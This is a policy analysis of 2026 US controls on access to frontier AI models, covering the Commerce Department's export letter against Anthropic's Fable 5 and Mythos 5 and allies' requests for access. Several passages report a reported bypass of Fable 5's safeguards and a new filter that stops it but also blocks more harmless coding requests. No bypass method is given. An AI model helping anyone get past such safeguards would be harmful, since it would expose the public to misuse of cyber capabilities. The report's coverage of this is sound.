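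An ally might have to accept terms at least as strict as the US rules on storage and logging, because Washington seems unlikely to let a foreign government use an unreleased model under weaker security than it requires of its own staff. Officials also encouraged companies to submit models as close to public release as possible. This makes the test results more relevant to the final product, but leaves less time before launch to fix problems or bring in anyone else.

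Axios reported that it was unclear which trusted partners would get early access and whether foreign governments could qualify. Its article *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* reported that the European Union declined to comment and Britain did not respond to several requests. Neither the order nor the reported text rules allies out. G7 leaders had discussed access for "trusted partners" in June, but there is no sign that the framework uses the term as they did.

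On 10 September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the administration had still not released the framework. It remained unreleased on 13 October, according to Conner's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI* (2026). One open question was whether the framework prevents companies from sharing their models with other governments. If it does, a developer's promise to an ally could conflict with its agreement with the US government.

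### Membership of the partner list

By September, companies were competing to join the trusted partners but knew little about how to get in. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* described membership as possibly among the most sought-after in corporate America. The administration does not appear to have published a list of members or criteria for joining since then.

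Few selection criteria are therefore known. The order gives two purposes for early access, secure innovation and the protection of critical infrastructure, but no test for applicants. The partners in the GPT-5.6 preview were American, as were the first organisations to regain Mythos 5 in June and, reportedly, the first to get Mythos 5.1 in September. This suggests that nationality has mattered in the first round of access. O'Brien describes the Mythos 5 group as cyber defenders and infrastructure providers, but it is unclear whether officials drew it from the same list as OpenAI's partners.

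A foreign organisation can still get a restricted model later, as Glasswing's allied members reportedly did. Their access is better evidence of what the US government tolerates after a model's first weeks than of who can be a trusted partner before release.

Critics object that officials with this much discretion can reward their friends. Conner, in the Center for American Progress article, describes two hypothetical abuses that the public might never find out about. The administration could give the Republican National Committee early access to a model before an election while refusing the Democrats. A president could also hold back one company's model and let a competitor, perhaps one in which his family has invested, release its own.

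These cases are hypothetical, and Conner does not claim that anyone has yet received or lost access for such reasons. He concedes that the restrictions on Anthropic's models may have been legitimate. But he argues that the administration's record, including its legal fight with Anthropic over a Defense Department contract, gives people little reason to trust it with secret decisions. That worry seems reasonable whether or not officials have abused the process so far, since secrecy would hide most of the evidence.

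A less dramatic kind of favouritism has probably happened already. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) describes a coalition of groups from left and right that called for the rules to be published. Large companies had seen them, while open-source developers mostly had not. A big developer can plan its launch around the review and advise its preferred customers on how to qualify. A smaller company has to guess at the rules, and so does an allied government unless officials brief it privately.

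The administration argues that it needs to work closely with industry and that heavier regulation would do more harm. Starks (2026) reported in *National cyber director* on 1 October that Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, had warned against overregulating AI and called for deeper collaboration with companies to counter China and protect critical infrastructure. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the order similarly presents security and continued American leadership in AI as compatible aims.

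Practical arguments also support discretion. Model capabilities change so quickly that a fixed definition of "state of the art" could be out of date within months. If the government published its benchmarks, developers could train their models to score just below the threshold, and adversaries would learn which attacks worry American officials most. A case-by-case process can also be fast. OpenAI's took less than two weeks from limited preview to general release.

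These arguments are much stronger for keeping the tests secret than for keeping the partner criteria secret. Anthropic publishes the entry conditions for its tiers without revealing how to attack anything. The government could likewise publish its criteria for trusted partners, and state whether allied agencies are eligible, while keeping the benchmarks classified. In June, another issue of Axios' *AI+ Government* described the alternative as a "shadow AI policy" of separate interventions without clear rules.

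Several senators have written to the administration asking for information about the framework. Conner wants Congress to require disclosure and court review whenever the executive restricts a model. Those safeguards would mainly help American companies. Published criteria would be more useful to an allied government, which could then see whether it was eligible and what security it needed in place before the next model arrived.

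## How export controls cut allies off in June 2026

On 12 June 2026, ten days after Trump signed the June executive order, the Commerce Department used a separate power to stop all foreigners, including allies, from using two of Anthropic's models. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told the company it needed a licence before giving any foreign person access to Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreign, so it switched both models off for everyone. Lutnick lifted the requirement on 30 June.

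### The legal power behind the letter

The United States controls exports of civilian technology with military uses under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) applies the Act through the Export Administration Regulations. An export control usually requires a company to apply for a licence, which the government can grant or refuse.

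BIS normally publishes a rule that binds everyone who sells a given item. It can also send a private "is informed" letter telling a single company that it now needs a licence, and the requirement takes effect at once. Commerce has often sent such letters to American exporters of chips and chipmaking equipment about particular customers in China, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) explains.

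The letters can be issued quickly partly because few people have to agree to them. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told a House committee in July that they do not need formal sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications. In the same testimony, he confirmed that the Anthropic letter had not gone through an interagency review (S&P Global, 2026). The State Department, which handles relations with allies, therefore had no formal chance to object.

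Lutnick relied on two legal grounds, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One is the emerging technologies section of the 2018 Act. As set out in the U.S. Code, it directs the president to run an interagency process, with a public comment period, to identify new technologies essential to national security. Commerce must then control exports of those technologies, and it can do so provisionally by informing a person that they need a licence. An export control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used this power before, in a story carried by Dawn as *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

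The other ground is a regulation aimed at foreign military intelligence. BIS's *§ 744.22 Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country)* lets the bureau require a licence if there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries. Those countries include China, Russia, Belarus and Venezuela, but no member of the Five Eyes. Lutnick could still argue that a model supplied to Australia might end up in Chinese hands. But Mayer Brown knew of no earlier case in which BIS had used these grounds to require a licence for every foreign person, whatever their country or purpose.

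Both grounds are a poor fit for allies. When Commerce sets the level of control under the 2018 Act, it must consider which countries the US already restricts and who is likely to use the technology. A uniform worldwide requirement is hard to reconcile with that duty. The military intelligence regulation also requires BIS to review licence applications with a presumption of denial. If BIS followed that text, Anthropic's application to supply an Australian hospital would have faced the same presumption as one to supply a Russian company.

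### Foreign persons and deemed exports

The licence requirement covered exports to "any destination worldwide" and to any foreign person "wherever located", according to the extract in News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg story. A foreign person is broadly anyone who is not a US citizen or lawful permanent resident, or any organisation not incorporated in the United States. People with certain protected status are exempt, according to BIS's *Deemed Exports*.

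The letter applied inside the United States because of the deemed export doctrine. If an American company releases controlled technology to a foreign person on US soil, the law treats the release as an export to that person's country. Under BIS's *§ 734.13 Export* (2016), that is the country where the person most recently became a citizen or permanent resident. Releasing controlled technology to a Canadian engineer in Seattle would therefore count as an export to Canada. Anthropic could not have complied simply by blocking connections from abroad, and the letter also barred the company's own foreign employees from the models.

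### Why hosted access is a doubtful export

In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, writes that the weights are the part of a model that fits most cleanly into export law, because they are the technology itself. But customers with hosted access never receive the weights, so a control on weights alone would have affected some of Anthropic's foreign employees but not allied customers.

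To reach those customers, Commerce had to treat sending a prompt and receiving an answer as a release of the model. The regulations define a release as an inspection that reveals technology or source code to a foreign person, or a spoken or written exchange of technology or source code with one (Code of Federal Regulations' *15 C.F.R. § 734.15* (2016)). Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, the most detailed public analysis of the question, argues that ordinary use is not a release because the user never sees the weights, the architecture or the source code.

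Commerce's best reply may be that users could distill a model by sending it a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers. Anthropic itself has warned that Chinese laboratories do this. The Harvard essay answers with an analogy to ordinary software, where the deemed-export rule excludes object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though a patient engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from it. The analogy seems right. Distillation is also a weaker reason to exclude an allied ministry than to exclude anonymous users, because the developer can watch the ministry's account for unusual volumes of questions.

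Commerce could instead have tried to control particular answers. Rozenshtein points out that "technology" in the regulations includes information necessary to develop or use controlled items, which might cover some of what a model writes about cyberattacks. That theory would justify blocking dangerous answers, but not a ban on all foreign use unless Anthropic's filters did not work. Lutnick's letter named the models and did not mention individual answers, according to the Harvard essay.

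BIS's past advice also counts against the letter. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which Mayer Brown found still posted on the bureau's website, BIS said that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give Commerce authority over remote use. The vote suggests many lawmakers thought the department lacked that authority, although they may just have wanted to settle doubts about it.

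No court has settled the question, so Commerce can make the same claim about the next model. Legion LegalTech, a Fable 5 customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its authority and that the model and its answers are "informational materials", which US sanctions law protects from control. According to the Harvard essay, the export regulations lack that protection, but the section of the 2018 Act that Lutnick cited appears to import it through a cross-reference. Legion dropped the case once access returned, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, a notice from Spencer Fane, the firm that represented it.

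### What Commerce left unexplained

Commerce did not publish the 12 June letter, which became public when Bloomberg printed it four days later. Lutnick cited the risk of foreign military intelligence use, but he did not explain what that use would be or give evidence that it was likely.

Four members of the House, two from each party, sent him questions on 18 June. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), they asked for the technical evaluations, the criteria for restoring access and the name of the person who would decide. They also asked whether other models had the same capability and whether Commerce had followed the process for identifying an emerging technology. Kessler answered only a little of this when he testified a month later. He attributed the department's assessments to CAISI, its testing centre, and denied that the letter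 was based on a phone call from Amazon's chief executive.

Several parts of the legal basis do not appear to have become public since then, including the evidence of a military intelligence risk, any finding that frontier models are an "emerging technology" under the 2018 Act, and the reasoning by which remote use became an export. An ally has no official interpretation to consult about whether its own access is at risk.

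### From launch to shutdown, 9 to 12 June

On Tuesday, 9 June, Anthropic launched Fable 5 for the public and the less restricted Mythos 5 for a small number of Glasswing partners. The US government, Britain's AISI and several private organisations had helped test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

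Accounts differ on whether the US government objected to the launch. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 and approved it. An administration official told Axios that officials had tried and failed to get the company to pause the release. The two sources may have been describing different days. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said the model was already on sale when officials learned of a flaw in its safeguards and asked Anthropic to fix or withdraw it.

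Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time on Friday, 12 June, when it was late evening in London and Saturday morning in Canberra. Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). That night, Anthropic suspended both models for all customers but left its other models running, so allied users could switch to an older one.

The licence requirement made no exception for AISI, even though the institute had just helped to test the safeguards. Al Carns, a British MP and former armed forces minister, complained that British companies had been testing the model and British hospitals piloting it when a foreign government switched it off. Bracy collected this and other European reactions in *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*. Carns gave no figures, and three days gave hospitals little time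 to become dependent on a new model.

### The dispute over the safeguards

The government said it was worried that someone could get past Fable 5's safeguards and use the underlying cyber capabilities. Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, had reported a way to bypass the safeguards. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports the claim that the bypass gave access to the full cyber capabilities of Anthropic's more advanced model. A senior White House official told Politico that export controls were a "last resort" after hours of asking the company to cooperate.

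Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow and exposed nothing unique to its new models. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that several less capable models could find the same software flaws. Amazon's report also included one demonstration of how to exploit a flaw, and all eight other models Anthropic tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce it. About 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions.

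The public evidence favours Anthropic on this narrow technical point, but most of it comes from Anthropic, and the government may have had results it did not release. Anthropic also wrote that CAISI's researchers had tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong, which is hard to reconcile with an emergency.

Even if the safeguards had failed badly, a licence requirement for foreigners was an odd remedy, because the letter did not restrict Americans and an American criminal could have used the same bypass. A fault in Fable 5's safeguards also does not explain why Commerce barred vetted foreign partners from Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards by design.

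According to the official who spoke to Axios, the model had to stay locked down until the US government had hardened its own national security systems, which might take a few weeks. This explanation fits the letter better, but it comes from one anonymous official. If this was the real motive, the controls were meant to give the United States a head start, and an ally could not have escaped them by improving its own security.

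Christakis (2026), a law professor at the University of Grenoble Alpes, argues in *The Anthropic episode* against reading the order as a deliberate "kill switch" against Europe or any other ally. Nothing in the public record suggests that officials set out to punish allies. But the exclusion of allies was part of the order, not a side effect of the shutdown, because the letter would have let American users keep access if Anthropic had been able to separate them from other users.

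### The partial reopening and the end of the controls

Anthropic's technical staff met officials at the Commerce Department on 15 June, and talks continued for the next two weeks. On 26 June, Lutnick sent a second letter that lifted the Mythos 5 licence requirement for organisations named in an annex. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes the letter's main terms. The exemption also covered foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic. Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time", and Fable 5 stayed under export controls.

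The annex listed more than 100 organisations, all of them American. A British citizen employed by one of them could use Mythos 5 from that point, but the British government could not.

Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June. His letter ended the licence requirement for every kind of transfer of both models, including deemed exports, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic announced the change the same day and restored Fable 5 worldwide on 1 July. Bove's *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026) reported that Lutnick also confirmed the change. The letter's wording does not support S&P Global's later description of the withdrawal as a partial reversal.

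| Period in 2026 | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9–12 June | The public, worldwide | A small number of Glasswing partners |
| 12–26 June | No customers | No customers |
| 26–30 June | No customers | Approved US organisations, including their foreign staff |
| From 1 July | The public, worldwide | Approved US organisations, with wider access still under discussion |

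Allied members of Glasswing did not get Mythos 5 back as soon as the controls ended. On 30 June, Anthropic wrote that it was still coordinating with the government to extend access to its other "domestic and international partners". By then it no longer needed a licence to supply them, so it was apparently waiting for the government's informal agreement. An ally that followed only changes in the law would have expected access too early.

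### The terms of the lifting

Lutnick's letter of 30 June lists three commitments by Anthropic, according to Spencer Fane. The company would look for security risks and deal with them, work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and report malicious activity. The detailed terms are not public.

Anthropic said it had trained a new classifier, an automated filter that checks requests, which stops the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Fable 5 passes blocked requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The company admitted that the filter also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging. Allied users faced the same inconvenience as Americans, although allied governments had no known part in the negotiations.

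Anthropic also promised designated US government partners expanded pre-release access to models that advance the state of the art in areas relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards. Company staff would work alongside the government's testers. Anthropic agreed to share its threat reports before publishing them, provide computing power for joint research, and take part in the clearinghouse for software flaws.

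Anthropic made these promises only to the US government. It hoped the arrangement could become a template for global coordination, but it did not offer allied governments the same access or promise to warn them of a future suspension. The episode therefore brought Anthropic and the US government closer but left the allies' position largely unchanged.

Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Google also began drafting a common scale for judging how serious a bypass is. The draft scores a bypass on how much capability it adds, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can use it, and how easily others can find it. The scale might make a worldwide shutdown over a minor bypass less likely, but only if the government agreed to use it. Anthropic's announcement mentions no such agreement.

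Lutnick reserved Commerce's right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or if Anthropic broke its commitments. Spencer Fane objects that the letter contains no criteria for doing so and no promise of notice, a hearing or an appeal. The firm had represented Legion against the government, so it was not neutral, but its objection is sound on the quoted wording because "should circumstances change" could cover almost anything.

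Kessler made the threat more general in July. He told the House committee that the bureau has "tools at our disposal" to restrict a model if its developer skips the voluntary route in the June executive order, according to S&P Global. An allied government that relies on any American developer, not only Anthropic, has to allow for another letter from Commerce.

### Telling allied users from other foreigners

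Anthropic shut out everyone because the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. The law firm Chamberlain Hrdlicka attributes this to Anthropic's privacy practices. It says the company did not collect users' nationality, and that the shutdown could have been far narrower if it had.

An exemption for the Five Eyes would not have helped that evening. Even if Lutnick had exempted citizens of Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, Anthropic would still have been unable to tell a Canadian user from a Chinese one. Because a mistake could have brought criminal penalties, the safe choice would again have been to switch the models off.

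Location is easier to check than nationality but a poor substitute for it. A company can estimate a user's location from their network address, but a virtual private network can disguise that address. Exempting everyone in Australia would also admit Chinese and Russian nationals living there, which Commerce might not accept, while exempting only Australian citizens would exclude many of the people who maintain Australian hospital and bank systems. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advises AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need internal controls to establish users' nationality.

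Commerce's letter of 26 June suggests a more practical method. Commerce named organisations and exempted their foreign employees, so Anthropic had to know which organisation an account belonged to but did not have to check each employee's passport. An allied exemption could likewise use a list of approved ministries, cyber agencies and infrastructure operators. Anthropic's access programme now collects much of the necessary information when an organisation applies. It does not establish the nationality of everyone who later logs in, so a rule limited to Five Eyes citizens would still require the organisations to screen their own staff.

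A list of approved organisations would help few users of a public model such as Fable 5, because most have no approved employer to vouch for them. Checking everyone else's identity documents would be expensive and intrusive. In another shutdown, an allied exemption would probably keep the model running for a few hundred organisations while ordinary British or Australian customers lost access. Even then, Anthropic would need to have verified those organisations beforehand, since 90 minutes is too short to start checking, and be able to keep their accounts on while disabling the rest.

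## What the Five Eyes and G7 countries asked for and received

No specific proposal for a Five Eyes first-use right has come to light, even in coverage from October to December 2026, so there is no named sponsor, list of models, length of head start or American reply to assess. No published text grants such a right either. Allies made narrower requests, rarely as a group of five.

The closest thing to a group offer came from a company, OpenAI, which began briefing Five Eyes members on GPT-5.4-Cyber in April. According to Axios, OpenAI was also helping US state governments get the model at the time and hoped to reach local water utilities. Axios reported nothing to suggest that the allies had priority over these other potential customers.

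An older American bill would have set up an AI working group of the Five Eyes countries within 90 days of becoming law, with a plan due to Congress a month before that deadline. DefenseScoop reported in November 2023 that the bill had gone to three House committees. The bill concerned joint defence projects, so it would not have helped an ally that wanted an American company's commercial model.

The main requests of 2026 went through different channels and got different answers:

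| When | Who asked | What they sought | Answer | Result by early December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | Australia | A working relationship with Anthropic | Anthropic signed a non-binding memorandum | A channel for information, with no known promise of access |
| From May | European Union | Models for cyber defence | OpenAI offered its cyber model; Anthropic later supplied Mythos 5 to an EU agency | Some access, through the companies |
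| June | Britain | An exemption from the export controls | Anonymous US sources ruled it out | No exemption; Fable 5 returned to all countries at once |
| June | G7 governments | Access for "trusted partners" | Talks, mainly with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick | No published scheme |
| August | Five Eyes security ministers | "Timely access to frontier models" | The United States joined the commitment | No date, order of priority or US duty |

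### Britain's request for an exemption

*Cut off from the world's most powerful AI, Britain leans on Trump* (Ingham, 2026) reports that Downing Street was pressing the White House to exempt Britain by the Monday after the export controls of 12 June. Keir Starmer, then prime minister, asked for British nationals and companies to regain access to both Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to a New York Post story reposted in Awesome Capital's *Trump officials won’t let G7 access Anthropic’s most advanced AI models* (2026).

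That request was broad because Fable 5 was a public model. Britain got neither a national exemption nor a place on the list of approved organisations that Commerce drew up on 26 June.

The Telegraph quoted someone close to President Trump as giving Britain "zero chance" of an exemption, according to TNW's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*. City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban* carries the same Telegraph quotation but describes the source only as familiar with the matter. An administration official told the Post that exempting any country, even a G7 ally, would be "completely illogical".

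None of these people spoke on the record, and the two articles that quote the "zero chance" remark both rely on one newspaper's source. But the Post had a separate source, and both accounts fit what happened.

The British government then denied that Starmer had sought an exemption. Miller (2026), in *US Export Controls Impact on UK Prime Minister's Advocacy*, dates the denial to the G7 summit in mid-June. Her article is partly about the market for AI-related crypto tokens and is not a strong source for a diplomatic dispute. As she summarises it, the denial concerns the prime minister himself, so it could be true even if his officials had asked for an exemption. But it contradicts the Post's report that the request came from Starmer.

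There is fairly good evidence that someone in the British government lobbied Washington, but it is less certain that Starmer personally asked for an exemption. City AM expected him to raise the matter with Trump at the summit, but neither City AM nor TNW reports what he said or how Trump replied.

Two weeks before Lutnick lifted the controls, City AM reported that administration officials had indicated any rollback would probably apply worldwide instead of favouring particular allies. The rollback did apply worldwide, and British users got Fable 5 back on the same day as users in countries with no intelligence ties to Washington. The lobbying may have added to the pressure for a quick settlement, but there is no public sign that it won Britain anything that other countries didn't get.

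In public, British ministers talked more about building AI at home than about securing a right to American models. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, said the most advanced AI in the world had been "cut off for everyone in Britain" and called for more "sovereign AI capability". He also linked the loss to defence, because the armed forces use the most capable models in drones, counter-drone systems and cyber security. TNW notes that Britain has no frontier model of its own, although the government had already set up a £500 million fund for domestic developers.

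Britain's technology relationship with Washington covered more than access to models. Days before Andy Burnham became prime minister, British diplomats tried to reassure Trump officials that he would not target American technology companies, according to PoliticsHome's *UK Diplomats Sought To Reassure US Over Tech Policy* (2026). This suggests that British officials were worried about giving Washington a new grievance while they depended on its goodwill. There is no evidence that they offered the reassurance in exchange for models.

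Despite the reassurance, another dispute arose in September, when the White House asked companies to keep new models from Britain's testers. It reversed the request in October. Butcher reported that the British government then prepared to push for tougher AI security measures and international regulation.

Britain's most recent public account of its talks is a written parliamentary answer of 3 December. David Reed, a Conservative MP, had asked whether the foreign secretary had spoken to his American counterparts about Anthropic's decision to pause the release of its next frontier model and about proposals to let the US government temporarily halt the development of advanced AI. In the reply, UK Parliament's *USA* (2026), the Foreign Office minister Chris Elmore said that Britain regularly engages with the United States on AI but did not say whether either subject had come up.

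Elmore pointed instead to AISI's testing of models before deployment and to the prime minister's call for international agreement on four "guardrails". Britain also plans to put AI safety at the top of the agenda during its G20 presidency. Elmore did not mention seeking earlier or guaranteed use of American models for British defenders. That does not rule out private talks, but Britain's public priorities in December were testing and common safety rules. He cited no American promise to exempt Britain from another shutdown, or even to warn it first.

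### The G7 talks on "trusted partners"

The G7 summit opened in Evian-les-Bains, France, three days after the export controls took effect. At the opening dinner on 15 June, several delegations raised wider access to advanced models with American representatives. They spoke mainly to Lutnick, according to a diplomatic source in a Reuters story carried by The Jerusalem Post. The plan under discussion, first reported by the Financial Times, would let selected "trusted partners" use models from American companies such as Anthropic.

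Lutnick was the obvious person for the allies to approach, because he had signed the letter that cut them off and could change it. But he was also negotiating with Anthropic and still deciding whether the models should be available to anyone. City AM reports that he joined parts of that Monday's meeting between the company and Commerce officials remotely from the summit.

Reuters' sources did not say definitively who the partners would be. One, speaking anonymously because the talks were continuing, said they could be countries or companies. If a country qualified, its ministries and perhaps its companies could claim access through their government's status. If companies had to qualify individually, Canada's membership in the G7 or the Five Eyes would at most strengthen a Canadian bank's application.

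American practice since then has mostly followed the second approach. Commerce, OpenAI and Anthropic have all approved individual organisations rather than whole countries, perhaps partly because a company can check an applicant more easily than it can decide which parts of a foreign state to trust.

The choice also matters because the G7 and the Five Eyes have different members. Britain, Canada and the United States belong to both. Australia and New Zealand belong only to the Five Eyes, and France, Germany, Italy and Japan belong only to the G7. A scheme limited to G7 countries would have given Japan access before Australia, despite Australia's intelligence ties.

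The White House did not confirm the plan. An official said that the president's team had "an open line of communication with our allies" and remained committed to dealing with the security concerns about Anthropic's model. On the same day, the Post reported that G7 members would not regain access. Both reports could be accurate if American officials had ruled out an immediate exemption but were willing to discuss a scheme for later.

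According to Reuters, G7 countries could use the models to strengthen their defences against rivals such as China. The European Union, which also takes part in G7 summits, wanted Mythos so that it could study the model's implications. The term "trusted partner" could cover either purpose, and a government could get enough access to study a model but not enough to use it for defence.

Executives from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were due to join the leaders for lunch on 17 June. The companies' agreement would have mattered as well as Lutnick's, because under the June executive order, developers and the government choose early partners together. iTnews' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* reported that the leaders promised closer ties and discussed the details of the trusted-partner scheme. No list of partners or selection rules appears to have followed.

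The immediate pressure for an agreement eased when Lutnick lifted the controls on 30 June, but Anthropic was still working with the government on the harder question of access to Mythos 5 for its international partners. G7 foreign ministers considered AI safety risks and approaches to international governance when they met on 9 and 10 November, according to Elmore's answer. He did not mention the trusted-partner plan, and it is unclear whether anyone is still negotiating it.

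The EU made more visible progress with the companies. In May, OpenAI offered European partners its cyber model. Tech Brew's *GPT for thee Mythos for me* quotes George Osborne, who runs OpenAI's programme for governments, arguing that Europe's defenders should have the latest cyber capabilities. TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* noted that Anthropic gave Mythos 5 to the EU's cyber security agency, ENISA, in September.

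ENISA received the older version of Mythos, although Mythos 5.1 was already out. Still, an agency outside the Five Eyes was getting a restricted model in the same month that Britain's testers were reportedly losing access to new ones. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that American companies already rank the Five Eyes first for access.

### The Sydney communiqué of August 2026

The Five Eyes governments came closest to a joint position at the Five Country Ministerial, a meeting of their home affairs, interior and security ministers, in Sydney on 25 and 26 August. Australia chaired the ministerial this year. AI and national security was one of its five priorities, alongside state threats, terrorism, the security of major events and organised crime.

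The communiqué, published by the Australian Department of Home Affairs, mentions access in part of one sentence. The ministers committed to "deepen collaboration with industry" on national security and public safety, "including enabling timely access to frontier models". The access is meant to "support secure innovation and strengthen cyber security".

In that sentence, access is an example of collaboration with industry. The ministers did not promise to supply models to one another. They also did not promise to let willing companies supply them, which is the promise an ally would have needed in June. The United States could say it was keeping its commitment by working closely with Anthropic and OpenAI, as it already does.

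"Timely" access also does not guarantee a head start. It could mean access before the public, at the same time as American defenders, or soon enough to repair a particular flaw. The text does not specify the users, who might be cyber agencies, infrastructure operators or ordinary businesses. "Frontier models" might include models that anyone can already buy.

The stated purpose offers allies some encouragement because it closely matches the reason the June executive order gives for admitting trusted partners early. The drafters may well have had the order's partner tier in mind. If so, no published text comes closer to connecting the Five Eyes with it. But the communiqué does not mention the order or use the term "trusted partner", and similar wording would not make an ally eligible.

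Ministers used firmer language about lawful access to data, which they had wanted for longer than access to frontier models. In the conclusion, they called it "essential" for investigating serious crimes and committed to working with industry "to ensure these capabilities are maintained". The sentence on frontier models has no equivalent promise to maintain access once a country has it. Such a promise would have been a natural request for allies after the shutdown in June, but there is no public record of whether they made it.

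The ministers also discussed which characteristics of a model might require extra government scrutiny. This could be more useful than the line on access, because the US threshold for a covered frontier model is classified and a shared understanding of these characteristics would help allies predict which models the US might restrict. However, the communiqué records only a discussion and lists no characteristics. The countries also compared lessons from national exercises in which officials rehearsed their response to AI-related risks.

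The choice of ministers limited what the Sydney meeting could deliver. Home affairs and security ministers can direct police, border and domestic security work, but in the United States the Commerce Department controls export licences and the White House has led the talks with developers over early access. A firm American promise would have needed the agreement of both. The British government published the *Five Country Ministerial Communiqué 2026* (2026) online two days after the meeting and classed it as a policy paper rather than a treaty.

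Events in September showed how little the communiqué required. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September, six days after the meeting ended, and reportedly did not give it to AISI beforehand. Later that month, the White House made its request to keep new models from British testers. Britain could reasonably have complained that this went against the spirit of Sydney, but the United States had not broken the communiqué's terms, which set no deadline and guarantee no ally a place in the order of access.

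The ministers left the practical work undone. The communiqué assigns nobody to negotiate with the companies, and it sets no date for reporting back.

### Canada, Australia and New Zealand

Canada's best-documented position is a warning about dependence. According to TNW, Prime Minister Mark Carney compared the Anthropic shutdown to the 2008 financial crisis at the G7 and spoke of "model risk" when critical infrastructure relies on a single provider. In banking, the term usually means the risk of losing money by trusting a faulty mathematical model, but Carney, a former central banker, used it for the risk that a model might become unavailable.

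His argument does not by itself justify a first-use right, because early access to Anthropic's models could leave Canadian hospitals and banks more dependent on one company unless they also kept a substitute ready. Canada took part in the Evian talks, but TNW does not report a separate Canadian request for an exemption, so it is unclear whether Carney wanted guaranteed access to American models or mainly wanted Canada to rely less on them.

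In March, Australia's Albanese government made Anthropic the first corporate partner in its national AI plan, according to IBTimes UK's *Five Eyes Sounds Alarm Over AI Threat*. Under a non-binding memorandum, participating companies agree to stay in contact with officials about technological advances.

As chair of the Sydney meeting, Australia was well placed to put access on the agenda, though the communiqué does not record which country proposed the wording. The meeting mattered more to Australia and New Zealand than to Britain and Canada, which had been able to raise the subject as G7 members. Australia does not appear to have published a request for an exemption or for priority over other allies.

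New Zealand's view is the hardest to establish. Its minister joined the Sydney commitment, and its cyber security agency signed the joint warning in June. Anthropic reportedly included New Zealand organisations in Project Glasswing. None of this shows whether the government wants access for its own agencies, would prefer to rely on Australian or American help, or has approached Washington separately.

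### NATO and the Ankara summit

NATO's July summit in Ankara was another possible channel, but there is no clear public record of a decision there on restricted models. NATO itself reportedly received access through Project Glasswing in June, though this would not automatically extend to its members' hospitals, banks or ministries.

NATO would also be an awkward way to give the Five Eyes priority. Australia and New Zealand are not members, and NATO decides by consensus among 32 countries, most of which would have little reason to approve a scheme that favoured three of them. It could more plausibly agree common security standards for organisations that use restricted models, but it is unclear whether any government has proposed this.

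### The US view of what allies are owed

The administration has given several reasons for keeping allies waiting, and what an ally could do depends on the reason. One is that the United States needs to protect the technology. Human Events' *Trump admin will not give G7 allies access* (2026), a write-up of the Post's story, includes the line "It's America making sure the technology is protected." An ally might hope to address that concern with strict security and careful vetting of its users.

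Another reason is that the United States should secure itself first. In September, the White House wanted US systems to be secure before companies shared new models with partners, according to Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). An anonymous official had given much the same explanation for the shutdown in June. Since it came up again three months later, in a dispute over different models, it is more likely to be settled policy.

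An ally given this reason can do little but wait, and the wait has no obvious end because defenders never finish securing a country's computers. Unless officials set a fixed period or a specific list of systems to secure, they can always argue that the American work needs more time.

The administration also defended the September request by arguing that the United States should be the first to check the models because their developers are American companies. Kommersant reports this argument and Trump's view that "globalist" organisations should not interfere in the development of American models. The administration's argument would still allow Britain to test a model second, but Trump's view is harder to reconcile with any foreign role before release.

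According to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026), the administration judges allies by how they help the United States win the AI race, and shared values and security interests are no longer enough. It describes advanced models, chips and computing infrastructure as becoming tools of American influence. Under this standard, an ally would have to offer something in return for access, such as investment or technical help.

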